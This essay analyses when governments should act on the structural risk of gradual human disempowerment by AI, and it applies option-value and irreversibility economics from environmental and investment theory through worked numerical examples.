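# Acting early or waiting for evidence on structural AI risk: option value, irreversibility and learning

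## The choice between acting now and waiting

Structural AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) does harm by changing incentives, institutions and the distribution of power, rather than through a single accident or misuse. One version is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces their participation. Nobody has shown or ruled out that such a loss is under way, so governments have to decide when to act. If they restrict some uses of AI now, they act on weak evidence and may bear the cost of a measure that does nothing useful. If they wait for clear evidence, the same measure may cost more or achieve less. Economists have long studied similar choices, mostly for firms deciding when to make an investment they can't easily recover, such as a plant or a mine. Two of their tools, real-options theory and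 sequential decision analysis, also apply to AI policy, though imperfectly.

### Structural risk and gradual disempowerment

The structural view of AI risk began as an objection to the way analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this directs attention to the last link of a causal chain, the person who abused the tool or the machine that failed. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced states to mobilize fast and either completely or not at all. This helped to spread the war, although the trains ran just as their builders intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe test for a structural cause by asking whether the level of risk would fall if one agent behaved differently. If it would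 stay basically the same, the cause lies in the structure.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind use nearly the same test in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They define structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems, and that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's goals or one system's safety controls. They leave these risks out of their plan because, they argue, addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. The decision whether to act now or wait therefore falls mostly to governments.

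In a hypothetical example, a public agency with a long backlog of disability benefit claims lets an AI system draft decisions, which caseworkers check and sign. The backlog shrinks. Managers notice that caseworkers hardly ever change a draft, so they let the system decide simple claims alone. The budget office stops replacing caseworkers who retire, and the training course closes because few people want to learn a job that seems about to disappear. The rules also grow more intricate, because the software can handle more detail than people could. Ten years later, a new minister wants human officials to make the decisions again. She has the legal authority to order this, but the agency no longer employs anyone who can do the work, training new staff would take years, and claimants need their money this month. The agency keeps the system, and the minister limits her policy to what it can handle.

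Nothing malfunctioned in this story and nobody acted in bad faith. One manager's refusal would have changed little, because a successor would have been offered the same savings in the next budget round. The software doesn't need goals of its own for this to happen. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can lose it without any AI gaining it, at levels of capability far below superintelligence. The minister has lost control in this sense, because she can still set the goal but has no means of reaching it.

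*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that something like this could happen to whole societies. It gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well. People steer these systems openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so they have to keep people reasonably well off. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has lived in a society without it. Both reasons weaken once machines do the work more cheaply. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think, much like governments with large oil revenues today. The paper describes all the pressures in the benefit agency: the appeal of administrative efficiency, early cuts to training for jobs that machines may soon take, and a bureaucracy so opaque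 that reviewing it may require still more AI.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence incrementally, without a leap in AI capability or a scheming AI, because it is enough for individuals and institutions to follow their local incentives. They also argue that this loss could become "effectively irreversible", through two mechanisms. The first is mutual reinforcement. Firms that profit from replacing people can spend the proceeds on shaping law and opinion, and a state that compensates people for lost wages gains leverage over them. The second is that the loss weakens the means of correcting it, such as the bargaining power of labour and the discretion of officials who might refuse an order. They believe that intervention is still possible now.

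Irreversibility is the less well supported of the two claims. An agency without caseworkers can still train new ones, though slowly and at great expense. A whole society would pass the point of return only if reinforcement closed off every route back at roughly the same time. The paper argues for this from mechanisms and historical analogies, since there is no case to observe. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption has held so far, but it seems harder to accept that institutions will keep giving way at every step.

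There is little direct evidence of structural AI risk. *How are AI agents used* (2026), which draws on 177,000 tools for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision), calls the agents' structural risks "mostly theoretical". There is some evidence for individual steps by which harm could develop. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, as the signing caseworkers were doing. It reports no overall effect on employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in a few exposed occupations such as writing. These findings make the first steps of the agency's story believable, but don't settle whether the last ones would follow.

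### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) describes an "evidence dilemma" facing policymakers. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The report was written with guidance from more than 100 experts and from nominees of over 30 countries. It makes no policy recommendations and does not take a side on whether to act or wait.

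The previous year's edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had given a milder warning that measures taken early, on limited evidence, might prove ineffective or unnecessary. Entrenchment is a more serious problem because a legislature can repeal an unnecessary rule and lose only what it has spent, whereas an entrenched rule keeps costing money and may prevent the adoption of something better. The 2025 edition also mentioned easing the dilemma with early warning systems that trigger specific measures when new evidence of a risk arrives.

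Those who accept the dilemma still disagree about where to lean. Shah and colleagues lean towards precaution for severe harms, which they consider too serious to let happen before deciding how to prevent them, but they leave more speculative risks to later research. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that too high a standard of proof leads to systematic neglect of certain risks. They recall the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, in which calls for evidence-based policy served to delay regulation and protect industry. These precedents show that a demand for more evidence can be a tactic, though not that it is one in any given case. Casper and colleagues still want governments to use evidence, and they want the first rules to be ones that produce it.

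David Collingridge described an earlier form of this dilemma, which he called the dilemma of control, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his formula: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, the technology has become part of the economy and society, and changing it is expensive, difficult and slow. Collingridge emphasises a point that is less prominent in the evidence dilemma, which is that waiting reduces society's power to respond as well as exposing it to harm. Knowledge grows with time while control falls, so the right moment to act depends on how fast each changes, which his argument does not settle in advance.

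According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how Collingridge's dilemma has worked out for other technologies, risk management has done better where people understood the causal mechanism well or could build precaution into equipment and bureaucratic routine. It has done worse with newly identified mechanisms, with risks that depend heavily on how people and politics respond to an innovation, and with diffuse, loosely defined technologies. Structural AI risk has all three of these unfavourable features.

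### Two things that waiting can mean

A legislature that wants to wait can delay the rule, letting AI spread in the meantime, or it can delay the deployment of AI, which usually takes a rule. Both count as caution, but they lead to opposite policies. In the benefit agency's case, parliament would either not regulate delegation until it knows more, or the agency would keep deciding claims by hand until somebody does.

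Writers on both sides borrow the idea of a real option from finance. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a costly step later, after more is known. The option value of waiting is the expected gain from deciding later with more information instead of committing now. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, applies this to legislation: regulators hold an option to regulate, and an AI bill passed too soon uses it up. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, apply it to deployment of the technology. In their model, the scale of deployment can rise but never fall, so limiting it now preserves the option to halt later if bad news arrives. They use this model to derive a cap on how far a technology may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as information comes in. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, had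 already found that gradual adoption is best for society when it can learn about the risks over time. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, their reasoning is that changing course is easier before many industries depend on the new tools.

Rinehart treats the statute as the commitment, while Koh and Sanguanmoo treat deployment as the commitment. Anyone who invokes option value has already judged which step is harder to reverse, and most of the disagreement is about that judgment rather than the mathematics.

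Not every delay preserves an option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of firms adopting AI, repeats a caution from the management literature that the term "option" applies only where there is a credible right to act later, a limit to the losses in the meantime and a real decision at the end. A parliament that delays its rule on delegation meets these conditions if it will still be able to enforce the rule in ten years and if somebody will reopen the question. Gradual disempowerment, if it is happening, undermines the parliament's ability to enforce the rule later.

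Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of work by the economist Joshua Gans, similarly holds that the case for pausing deployment depends on learning about harms during the pause. If no such learning is possible, only someone who is very worried has a reason to stop. Delay also has a downside, since Gans (2024) expects regulation, or even the prospect of it, to slow the adoption of tools that can make workers more productive. Writing in June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and much had been learned from scaling. Their judgment is reasonable for visible harm, but it has less bearing on a loss of influence that might cause no visible harm for years.

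Some proposals avoid a strict choice between acting now and waiting. Bullock (2026), a legal researcher, looks for measures that keep the most options open. For example, a government could build the capacity to act before deciding whether to use it.

### What the decision depends on

A small example with illustrative numbers helps to keep the arguments apart. A society believes there is a probability p = 0.2 that disempowerment is under way. If it is, and nobody intervenes, the loss is D = 100 in arbitrary units. An intervention, such as a limit on delegating public decisions to AI, means giving up K = 10 now and prevents e = 90% of the loss. Waiting here means postponing the intervention while AI spreads.

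The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. If the society never intervenes, it has a one in five chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 20. If it intervenes now, it pays 10 for certain and still has a one in five chance of losing another 10, an expected loss of 12. Acting now is therefore better than never acting by 8, even though there is a four in five chance that the intervention proves unnecessary. In general, acting now is better than never acting when the expected loss it prevents (p × e × D) exceeds its cost (K). With these figures, that is true for any probability above about 11%.

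All the amounts are present values, meaning what a future sum is worth today. At 3% interest a year, a loss of 100 in ten years has a present value of about 74. The amounts in the example already include this discount, so postponing a payment does not reduce it further.

The figure of 0.2 is a prior, a belief held before new evidence comes in, and should be updated when it does. Suppose 20 of 100 benefit agencies are dependent, meaning they can no longer take their decisions back from the machine. Each agency runs a drill in which staff must settle a week's claims unaided. Of the 20 dependent agencies, 15 fail, and 20 of the 80 sound ones also fail because their staff are out of practice. So 15 of the 35 agencies that fail are dependent, and a failure should raise the belief that an agency is dependent from 20% to about 43%. A pass should lower it to about 8%. An agency that fails is still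 more likely to be sound than dependent, but the two results fall on opposite sides of the example's 11% threshold, so the drill could change the decision.

Governments can usually choose to decide later, an option that comparing "now" with "never" leaves out. To weigh that option, they need to know the speed of learning and what delay destroys in the meantime, as well as the probability, the loss, and the cost and effect of the measure. The speed of learning depends on how soon evidence like the drill arrives and how well it separates dependent agencies from sound ones. An agency that runs its drill every year while it still employs caseworkers learns fast and gives up little by waiting. If it first runs the drill after the last caseworker has retired, it gets the same information, but nobody is left to take over the decisions if delegation is then limited.

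## How the value of waiting is calculated

Economists first calculated the value of delaying a decision by studying whether a government should preserve or develop wild land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published a model of that choice in 1974, as did Claude Henry. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, related their result to the value of information. The model corrected a common mistake in cost-benefit analysis, which was to replace an uncertain future benefit with its average and then decide as if nobody would ever learn more. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits to having done this himself. This mistake makes a permanent step look better than it is, because it ignores the option of waiting and not taking the step if the news is bad.

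### A model with two periods

In the model, a government decides in each of two periods whether to develop a tract of land. Development is permanent, so a government that builds in the first period has nothing left to decide in the second. The land's value in the second period, whether developed or left wild, is unknown at first but known by the time that period starts. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) stress the further assumption that this information arrives whether or not anyone has developed the land. For example, a botanist can test a wild plant for medicinal uses without anyone building a road to it.

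Suppose the government leaves the land wild for now. If it expects no news, it can only settle on the use with the higher average value. Economists write this as max[E], the larger of the two expected values. If it does expect news, it can look first and then take whichever use has turned out better, which gives it E[max], the expected value of the larger one. The option value is what it gains by looking first:

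option value = E[max] − max[E]

Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value because "option value" already had another meaning in environmental economics, one that depended on aversion to risk and could be negative. Quasi-option value can't be negative, because a government that has heard the news can still do what it would have done without it. On average, the news can't leave it worse off, and it gains whenever the news makes it switch. This follows from Jensen's inequality. The argument doesn't require aversion to risk either. It compares average amounts of money, so even a government indifferent to risk would prefer to see the result before deciding.

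Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the size of the correction with a wild perennial relative of corn from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders might use it to create a cheaper crop, but only if its habitat survives. In Fisher and Hanemann's partly hypothetical figures, developing the land has expected future benefits of $3.1 billion, against less than $0.8 billion for preserving it. An analyst who looked only at these averages would develop the land if doing so brought any extra benefit in the first period. The chance of learning what the plant is worth creates an option value of $328 million, so development is worthwhile only if it brings at least that much extra in the first period.

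A positive option value doesn't by itself justify waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected a critic who had confused it with the net benefit of preserving the land, which is negative if the benefits of building now are large enough. They quote Arrow and Fisher's original paper, where irreversibility reduces the benefits of a step and the analyst then weighs those benefits against the costs as usual. Fisher and Hanemann agree with the critic that option value isn't a separate benefit that can be estimated on its own. It comes out of a calculation that already includes the later choice, so adding it to the result counts it twice.

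### The value of waiting to intervene

The same arithmetic applies to the society that sees a 20% chance that disempowerment is under way. Intervening corresponds to building on the land, because the money spent cannot be recovered. Suppose the society waits until it learns for certain whether the threat is real, and the intervention still costs 10 and prevents 90% of the loss. There is an 80% chance that the threat is not real, in which case the society pays nothing. Otherwise it pays 10 for the intervention and suffers the remaining loss of 10. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.2 × (10 + 10) = 4.

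Acting now has an expected cost of 12, which is 8 less than never acting, and waiting lowers the expected cost by another 8. A measure can therefore be well worth its cost and still be worth postponing.

In this example, gains and losses are measured relative to never acting. Intervening gains 80 if the threat is real, because it prevents a loss of 90 at a cost of 10, and loses 10 if it isn't. With a 20% chance that the threat is real, the average gain is 8, which is better than doing nothing, so max[E] is 8. A society that already knows whether the threat is real intervenes only if it is, which gives an E[max] of 16. The difference is 8, which equals the cost of an unnecessary intervention, 10, multiplied by the 80% chance that it would be unnecessary. The only benefit of waiting here is avoiding that cost, since waiting doesn't reduce the damage from disempowerment.

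With other beliefs about the threat, and the same illustrative costs, the option value changes as follows:

| Probability that the threat is real | Never act | Act now | Wait for perfect news | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 10.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 11% | 11.1 | 11.1 | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| 20% | 20 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 50% | 50 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 90% | 90 | 19 | 18 | 1 |

The option value is the amount that waiting saves compared with the cheaper of the other two choices, acting now and never acting. It is highest when the probability that the threat is real is about 11%, where those two choices are equally costly. Below that probability, the news helps by revealing a threat that the society would have ignored, and above it, by sparing the society a needless expense. A society that is already nearly sure whether the threat is real gains little from waiting.

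The example allows only a full intervention or none. Hanemann cautions that some of his conclusions need modifying when the decision-maker can intervene partially.

### The value of news and the cost of delay

Firms face a similar problem when they decide when to build. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, imagines a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now has a net present value of $300. Waiting a year, and then building only if the price has risen, is worth $386 today. The right to postpone is therefore worth $86, even though building at once would be profitable on average. Pindyck also lets the firm insure itself against price changes on a futures market, and finds that it should still wait, because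 insurance evens out the firm's results but doesn't stop it from building a factory that it will regret if the price falls.

Pindyck and Avinash Dixit set out this approach at length in a 1994 book. Fisher tried to show that their option to postpone was formally the same as quasi-option value. He put the benefits of developing land into their equations and again arrived at E[max] − max[E]. He explained that the right to postpone and the information a firm gains by waiting each have value only because the firm has the other.

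However, the two values are not always equal. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in Fisher's proof that they are, and Fisher conceded the point that year. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the exact relation. Quasi-option value is how much more waiting is worth when news will arrive than when it won't, so it measures only the value of the news. The Dixit–Pindyck value is how much more the best plan is worth to someone who may wait than to someone who must act now or never, so it also includes the loss from delay. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) gives figures for the same factory with every sum doubled. The news is worth 227 and a year's delay costs about 55 in lost income, so the right to postpone is worth only 173.

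For the society deciding whether to intervene, both values are 8, but only because the example assumes that delay costs nothing. If the society decided today to intervene later, without any news in between, its expected cost would still be 12. If delay allows some damage or makes the measure more expensive, the value of the news overstates the case for waiting unless those costs are subtracted.

### How large the benefit must be

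News usually arrives gradually. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) let a project's value change continuously and unpredictably, as a share price does, and asked how high it must rise before a firm should pay an unrecoverable (sunk) cost. They intended the answer for governments as well, and their opening example is a canal through the Everglades.

In Pindyck's version of their model, V is the present value of the project's benefits if the firm invests today, and I is the sunk cost. The volatility σ is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in V, and r is the interest rate on safe assets. The payout rate δ is the share of V that the finished project would yield each year. The firm gives up this yield while it waits, like the rent from a building it hasn't bought yet.

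While the firm waits, its right to invest is worth F = aV^β. Here a is a constant, and β is the percentage by which the right gains value when V rises by 1%. It depends on the interest rate, the payout rate and the volatility:

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}

At the best moment to invest, the right to invest must be worth exactly what investing brings, so F = V − I. The two must also rise at the same rate as V rises, since otherwise the firm could do better by investing slightly earlier or later. This second condition means that F = V/β. Putting the two together gives V/β = V − I, and so the firm should invest once

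V = β/(β − 1) × I

With r and δ both at 4%, the formula for β simplifies to 1/2 + √(1/4 + 0.08/σ²). At a volatility of 20%, β is 2, and the firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. At 40%, β falls to about 1.37, and the required ratio of benefits to cost rises to about 3.7. Greater uncertainty raises this ratio because a firm that waits can profit from a large rise in V and avoid a large fall by not investing. As in the two-period model, this holds even for a firm that is indifferent to risk.

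A higher payout rate, which means a greater loss from delay, lowers the multiple. At 20% volatility, raising the rate from 4% to 8% reduces the multiple from 2 to about 1.4. For an intervention against disempowerment, the payout rate would stand for the protection that society forgoes each year without the measure. If it were zero, there would never be a reason to stop waiting, and if it were extremely high, the ordinary cost-benefit test would apply again. McDonald and Siegel also consider a project whose value may suddenly drop to zero, making the right to invest worthless. They show that the yearly chance of such a drop has the same effect as an increase in the interest rate. By their formula, a 4% chance each year would lower the multiple from 2 to about 1.6.

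In the example, the intervention costs 10 and prevents an expected loss of 18, which is 1.8 times its cost. This is just below the multiple required at 20% volatility. At 10% volatility, the required multiple is only about 1.4, so the society should act at once. A required multiple of 2 raises the probability threshold for intervening from 11% to 22%, and a required multiple of 3.7 raises it to about 41%.

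None of these multiples is a reliable guide for legislators on AI policy. A volatility of 20% is roughly that of the stock market, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for the benefit of limiting AI. The model also lets V rise without limit, while the expected benefit in the example can never exceed 90. Beliefs about disempowerment may not move like a share price either, since they could stay the same for years and then change suddenly. The direction of the effects still applies to AI policy. A measure whose benefit is very uncertain needs a higher expected benefit to justify acting now, unless delay would cause large losses.

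### The case for not passing AI bills

Lawyers and economists applied this reasoning to legislation well before AI became an issue. *The value of waiting in lawmaking* (Parisi and colleagues, 2004) treats a new law as an investment with a cost now and uncertain benefits later. According to Fagan and Khan's summary of the model, lawmakers should delay to the extent that the cost of making the law cannot be recovered, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the value of the rule is growing and its immediate benefits are small.

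Rinehart argued against hasty AI bills in an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. To critics who say the risks are too great to wait, he replies that American regulators can already use consumer protection, product recalls and the courts, as well as what he counts as more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI. He thinks that speculative risks are a matter for federal rather than state law, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". He doesn't quantify the benefits or harms of waiting, so the essay shows that waiting could have value but not that this value exceeds the harm from delay.

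The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) made a similar case to the White House science office in 2025, calling its approach "strategic forbearance". It recommends enforcing existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while agencies gather evidence. Its model is a 2004 American law on commercial spaceflight, which barred federal regulators from setting safety rules for the people on board until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. In the meantime, operators had to tell passengers about the risks and obtain their consent, and the aviation regulator continued to license launches and investigate accidents. ICLE credits this approach with helping to build a thriving industry and giving the regulator flight data for later rules.

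These arguments depend on the same assumptions that gave waiting a lower expected cost in the example. One is that the cost of a policy is sunk. If the society could get its 10 back whenever the threat proved unreal, acting now would also have an expected cost of 4, and waiting would save nothing. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions*, a comment on draft US guidance for cost-benefit analysis, argues that regulation is by nature hard to reverse. It cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that 67% of US regulations have never been updated. But a rule may stay unchanged because it still works, so this is weak evidence that governments can't repeal rules that don't work. Gibson and Tang, at the Harvard Kennedy School, also use real options, but they see AI regulation as an investment that governments can later expand, revise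 or abandon, and they would err on the side of caution in designing it.

Waiting also assumes that evidence of harm will arrive in time. This assumption fits spaceflight unusually well, because a crash is impossible to miss, the passengers have accepted the risk, and a serious incident would have ended the ban on new rules. Gradual disempowerment might produce no comparable event. In the benefit agency, for example, the backlog shrank and the managers were pleased. If agencies only look for fraud, discrimination and unsafe products, they will probably learn much about those harms but little about whether officials can still take back control of their decisions.

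Finally, waiting helps only if the later measure works. Rinehart's preference for detection makes sense if the society can still respond to what it detects. In the example, perfect news lowers the expected cost to 4 only because the later intervention is as cheap and effective as the early one. If the later intervention could no longer prevent anything, the expected cost of waiting would be 20, the same as never acting, even with flawless detection. The draft guidance that the Center for Growth and Opportunity was commenting on similarly warned that delay may be especially costly when a regulation protects against irreversible harm. The Center accepts that a regulation's expected value can exceed the value of waiting.

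Waiting also has a drawback that the example leaves out. Rinehart acknowledges that a regulator's option looks like uncertainty to the companies it might regulate. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, report that such uncertainty discourages investment, especially by smaller firms, and that the evidence for this is more consistent than the evidence on regulation itself, which is mixed. If they are right, leaving an AI bill undecided for years may hold back some of the innovation that the delay was meant to protect.

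### News that cannot change the decision

Even prompt and accurate news has no value if it could not change the decision. In Pindyck's example, the factory is worth $550 next year if the price falls to $50. If the factory cost less than $550 to build, the firm would want it at either price and would gain nothing by waiting. If it cost between $550 and $642, the firm would not build after a fall in price, but it should still build now, because the income it would lose by waiting a year is worth more than the news.

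The same is true of a weak test for disempowerment. Suppose a society starts from a belief of 20% and runs a drill that is equally likely to raise the belief to 25% or lower it to 15%. Both figures are above the 11% at which intervening beats never acting, so the society will intervene after either result. It learns something about the threat, but nothing that affects what it should do. Its expected cost is 12 with or without the drill, so the option value is zero.

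This gives a practical test of the claim that waiting preserves an option. Anyone who wants to postpone a limit on delegating public decisions to AI should be able to name a finding that would lead them to support it. A legislator who would vote against the limit whatever the evidence showed isn't waiting for information, and in the example that position has an expected cost of 20 rather than 4. A legislator who would vote for it regardless also has no reason to wait.

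## Irreversible damage against irreversible policy

In the running example, waiting for perfect news loses some or all of its advantage if disempowerment does lasting damage in the meantime. Environmental economists have studied the same conflict in pollution policy. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility, one that favors waiting and one that favors acting early. Waiting is favored when the spending required by a policy can't be recovered. A power company that has installed equipment to clean its exhaust gases can't get its money back if the gases prove harmless, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis makes early action look too attractive. Acting early is favored when the damage is lasting. If a pollutant stays in the air for a century, acting now brings a benefit that no later policy can, and the ordinary analysis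 makes early action look less attractive than it is.

In Arrow and Fisher's land model, only development was permanent, so waiting and protecting the land were the same thing. With pollution or AI, both acting and waiting have lasting effects. A limit on delegating public decisions to AI costs money and forgoes savings, while the lack of a limit may erode the skills and powers that officials would need to resume making those decisions themselves. Neither effect would be a reason to change the timing if the future were certain, because a government that knew all future costs and benefits could choose once and never regret it (Pindyck 2006, *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*).

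### A pollution policy that could wait ten years

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) illustrates this conflict with a numerical example. A government can spend $2 billion to permanently end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. The emissions add to a stock of pollution, of which 2% disappears each year. Each ton in the stock does $20 of damage a year for the first ten years, then either $10 or $30 a year permanently, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 4%, ending emissions now prevents an expected $2.5 billion of damage, which is $500 million more than it costs, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends it.

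The government could instead wait ten years and spend the $2 billion only if the damage rises to $30 a ton. Delaying the spending, with a 50% chance of never needing it, saves an expected $1.330 billion in present value. But waiting also allows pollution that acting now would prevent. The extra emissions of the first ten years do an expected $824 million of damage. If the damage then falls to $10 a ton, the government lets emissions continue, which adds an expected $419 million. Waiting therefore adds $1.243 billion of expected damage, which is $87 million less than it saves.

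Pindyck then changed only the share of the pollution that disappears each year, lowering it to 1%. The saving from waiting is still $1.330 billion, but the benefit of acting now rises to $1.492 billion, so acting now is better by $162 million. Half of a ton is gone after about 35 years at the original rate and after about 69 years at 1%. By Pindyck's formula, the two strategies are equally good at a rate of about 1.6%. Two people who agree on every other figure can therefore reach opposite conclusions because of a moderate disagreement about how long the damage lasts.

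The recommendation also changes if the government can recover enough of its spending by undoing the policy. If it can recover 90% of the $2 billion after ten years, acting now beats waiting by $98 million, even at the original 2% rate. If it can recover less than 62.5%, the refund makes no difference, because the government would keep the policy even if the pollution turned out to be the less damaging kind. By Pindyck's formula, acting now beats waiting only if the refund exceeds about 75%.

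He also let the government cut emissions partially, at a cost that rises with each further ton. When the first ton costs $4,000 to eliminate, waiting is worth $68 million more than acting now. When it costs $1,000, a larger immediate cut is worthwhile, and acting now is worth $76 million more than waiting. So even if waiting is better than adopting an expensive measure now, acting now can be better when the first steps are cheap.

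### How well a later intervention must work

The running example, whose numbers are illustrative, has the same structure. Suppose again that the society will learn for certain whether the threat is real and that intervening later still costs 10. The later intervention prevents a share e2 of the loss, which may be less than the 90% an early one prevents.

By acting now, the society gives up the expected saving of 8 from avoiding an unnecessary intervention, but it prevents more of the loss if the threat is real. That extra prevention is worth 0.2 × (0.9 − e2) × 100, which equals 8 when e2 is 50%. If a later intervention would prevent less than half of the loss, the society should therefore act now, even though waiting would reveal for certain whether the threat is real.

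The expected cost of acting now falls from 12 to 8 if the society can recover half of its 10 when the threat proves unreal. It spends 10, has an 80% chance of recovering 5, and still suffers an expected loss of 2. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the later intervention prevents at least 70% of the loss.

| Share of the loss that a later intervention prevents | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice if none of K is recoverable (acting costs 12) | Better choice if half of K is recoverable (acting costs 8) |
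|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | Wait | Wait |
| 70% | 8 | Wait | Equal |
| 50% | 12 | Equal | Act |
| 30% | 16 | Act | Act |
| 10% | 20 | Act | Act |

At 10%, the later intervention prevents damage worth only what it costs, so waiting is no better than never acting. If the society could recover all of its money, acting now would be better whenever delay made the intervention any less effective.

The threshold also depends on the probability that the threat is real. If nothing is recoverable, the threshold is about 33% for a society that puts this probability at 15%, and 80% for one that puts it at 50%. A society that thinks disempowerment unlikely may therefore prefer to wait even if delay causes a large loss of effectiveness, but one that thinks it as likely as not should wait only if the loss is small.

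### The good news principle

In Pindyck's pollution example, more uncertainty favours delay. He widened the range of possible harm from $10 or $30 a ton to $0 or $40, which leaves the average at $20. The saving from waiting stays at $1.330 billion, but the benefit of acting now falls from $1.243 billion to $824 million, because the pollution that the government would allow if the harm proved low would now do no harm at all. The advantage of waiting therefore rises from $87 million to $506 million. Waiting is still better, by $341 million, when only 1% of the pollution disappears each year.

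Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". The severity of the bad outcome doesn't affect the timing as long as the average stays the same. The government adopts the policy after bad news anyway, and the expected damage from the first ten years of emissions depends only on the average. But how much the government would regret having paid for the policy if the news is good does change. Pindyck adapted the idea from the economist Ben Bernanke, who found in 1983 that the possibility of bad news is what makes firms put off investing.

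The principle depends on damage rising in proportion to pollution. Pindyck's 2006 survey describes the opposite case, in which harm to health rises faster than the pollutant's concentration and the pollutant lasts a long time. A government can relax a limit that proves too strict, but it can't remove pollution it has already allowed, so the possibility of bad news is a reason to set a stricter limit today. A model by Saphores and Carr also includes both kinds of irreversibility. In it, a small amount of environmental uncertainty has no simple effect, but a large amount makes it best to curb emissions immediately.

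For disempowerment, the principle holds if the expected loss stays the same. Suppose the probability that the threat is real falls from 20% to 10%, while the loss if it is real doubles to 200. The expected loss without intervention is still 20, and acting now still costs 12. The cost of waiting for perfect news falls from 4 to 3, because the society is more likely to learn that it doesn't need to intervene. Waiting is now worthwhile if the later intervention prevents at least 45% of the loss, down from 50%.

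People who call disempowerment highly uncertain, however, usually mean that the loss might be much greater than they assumed, without thinking the threat any less likely. If the probability stays at 20% and the loss could be 100 or 300 with equal chances, the expected loss doubles to 40. The later intervention must then prevent at least 70% of the loss, so this kind of uncertainty favours acting now. Pindyck warns against confusing the effect of a wider range around the same average with the effect of a possible catastrophe, which probably raises the expected benefit of a policy.

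In the example, the loss cannot fall below zero, so uncertainty about its size can raise the expected loss more than it can lower it. Uncertainty about the benefits of AI can instead raise the expected cost of limiting its use, because that cost would exceed 10 if AI turned out to be unusually valuable. Anyone who cites uncertainty as a reason to wait or to act therefore needs to say whether it changes the expected loss, the expected cost of the measure, or only the range around them.

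### Whether the prospect of learning favours caution

Economists have also asked more generally whether a society that expects better information later should be more careful today. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compared decision-makers who have the same beliefs now but will learn different amounts before their next decision. If the first step is all-or-nothing and permanent, the prospect of more information can only discourage it. In another of his examples, a planner who can turn farmland into highways but cannot reverse the change leaves more farmland intact if more information is coming. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

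The effect doesn't hold for every step that limits later choices. Someone who spends money today can't save it tomorrow, but Epstein showed that the prospect of better information could lead a person to spend either more or less. Under his general condition, better information leads to a larger first step if the benefit of taking that step a little further is a convex function of beliefs (its graph curves upwards), and to a smaller step if the function is concave (its graph curves downwards). If the function is neither, the result can go either way.

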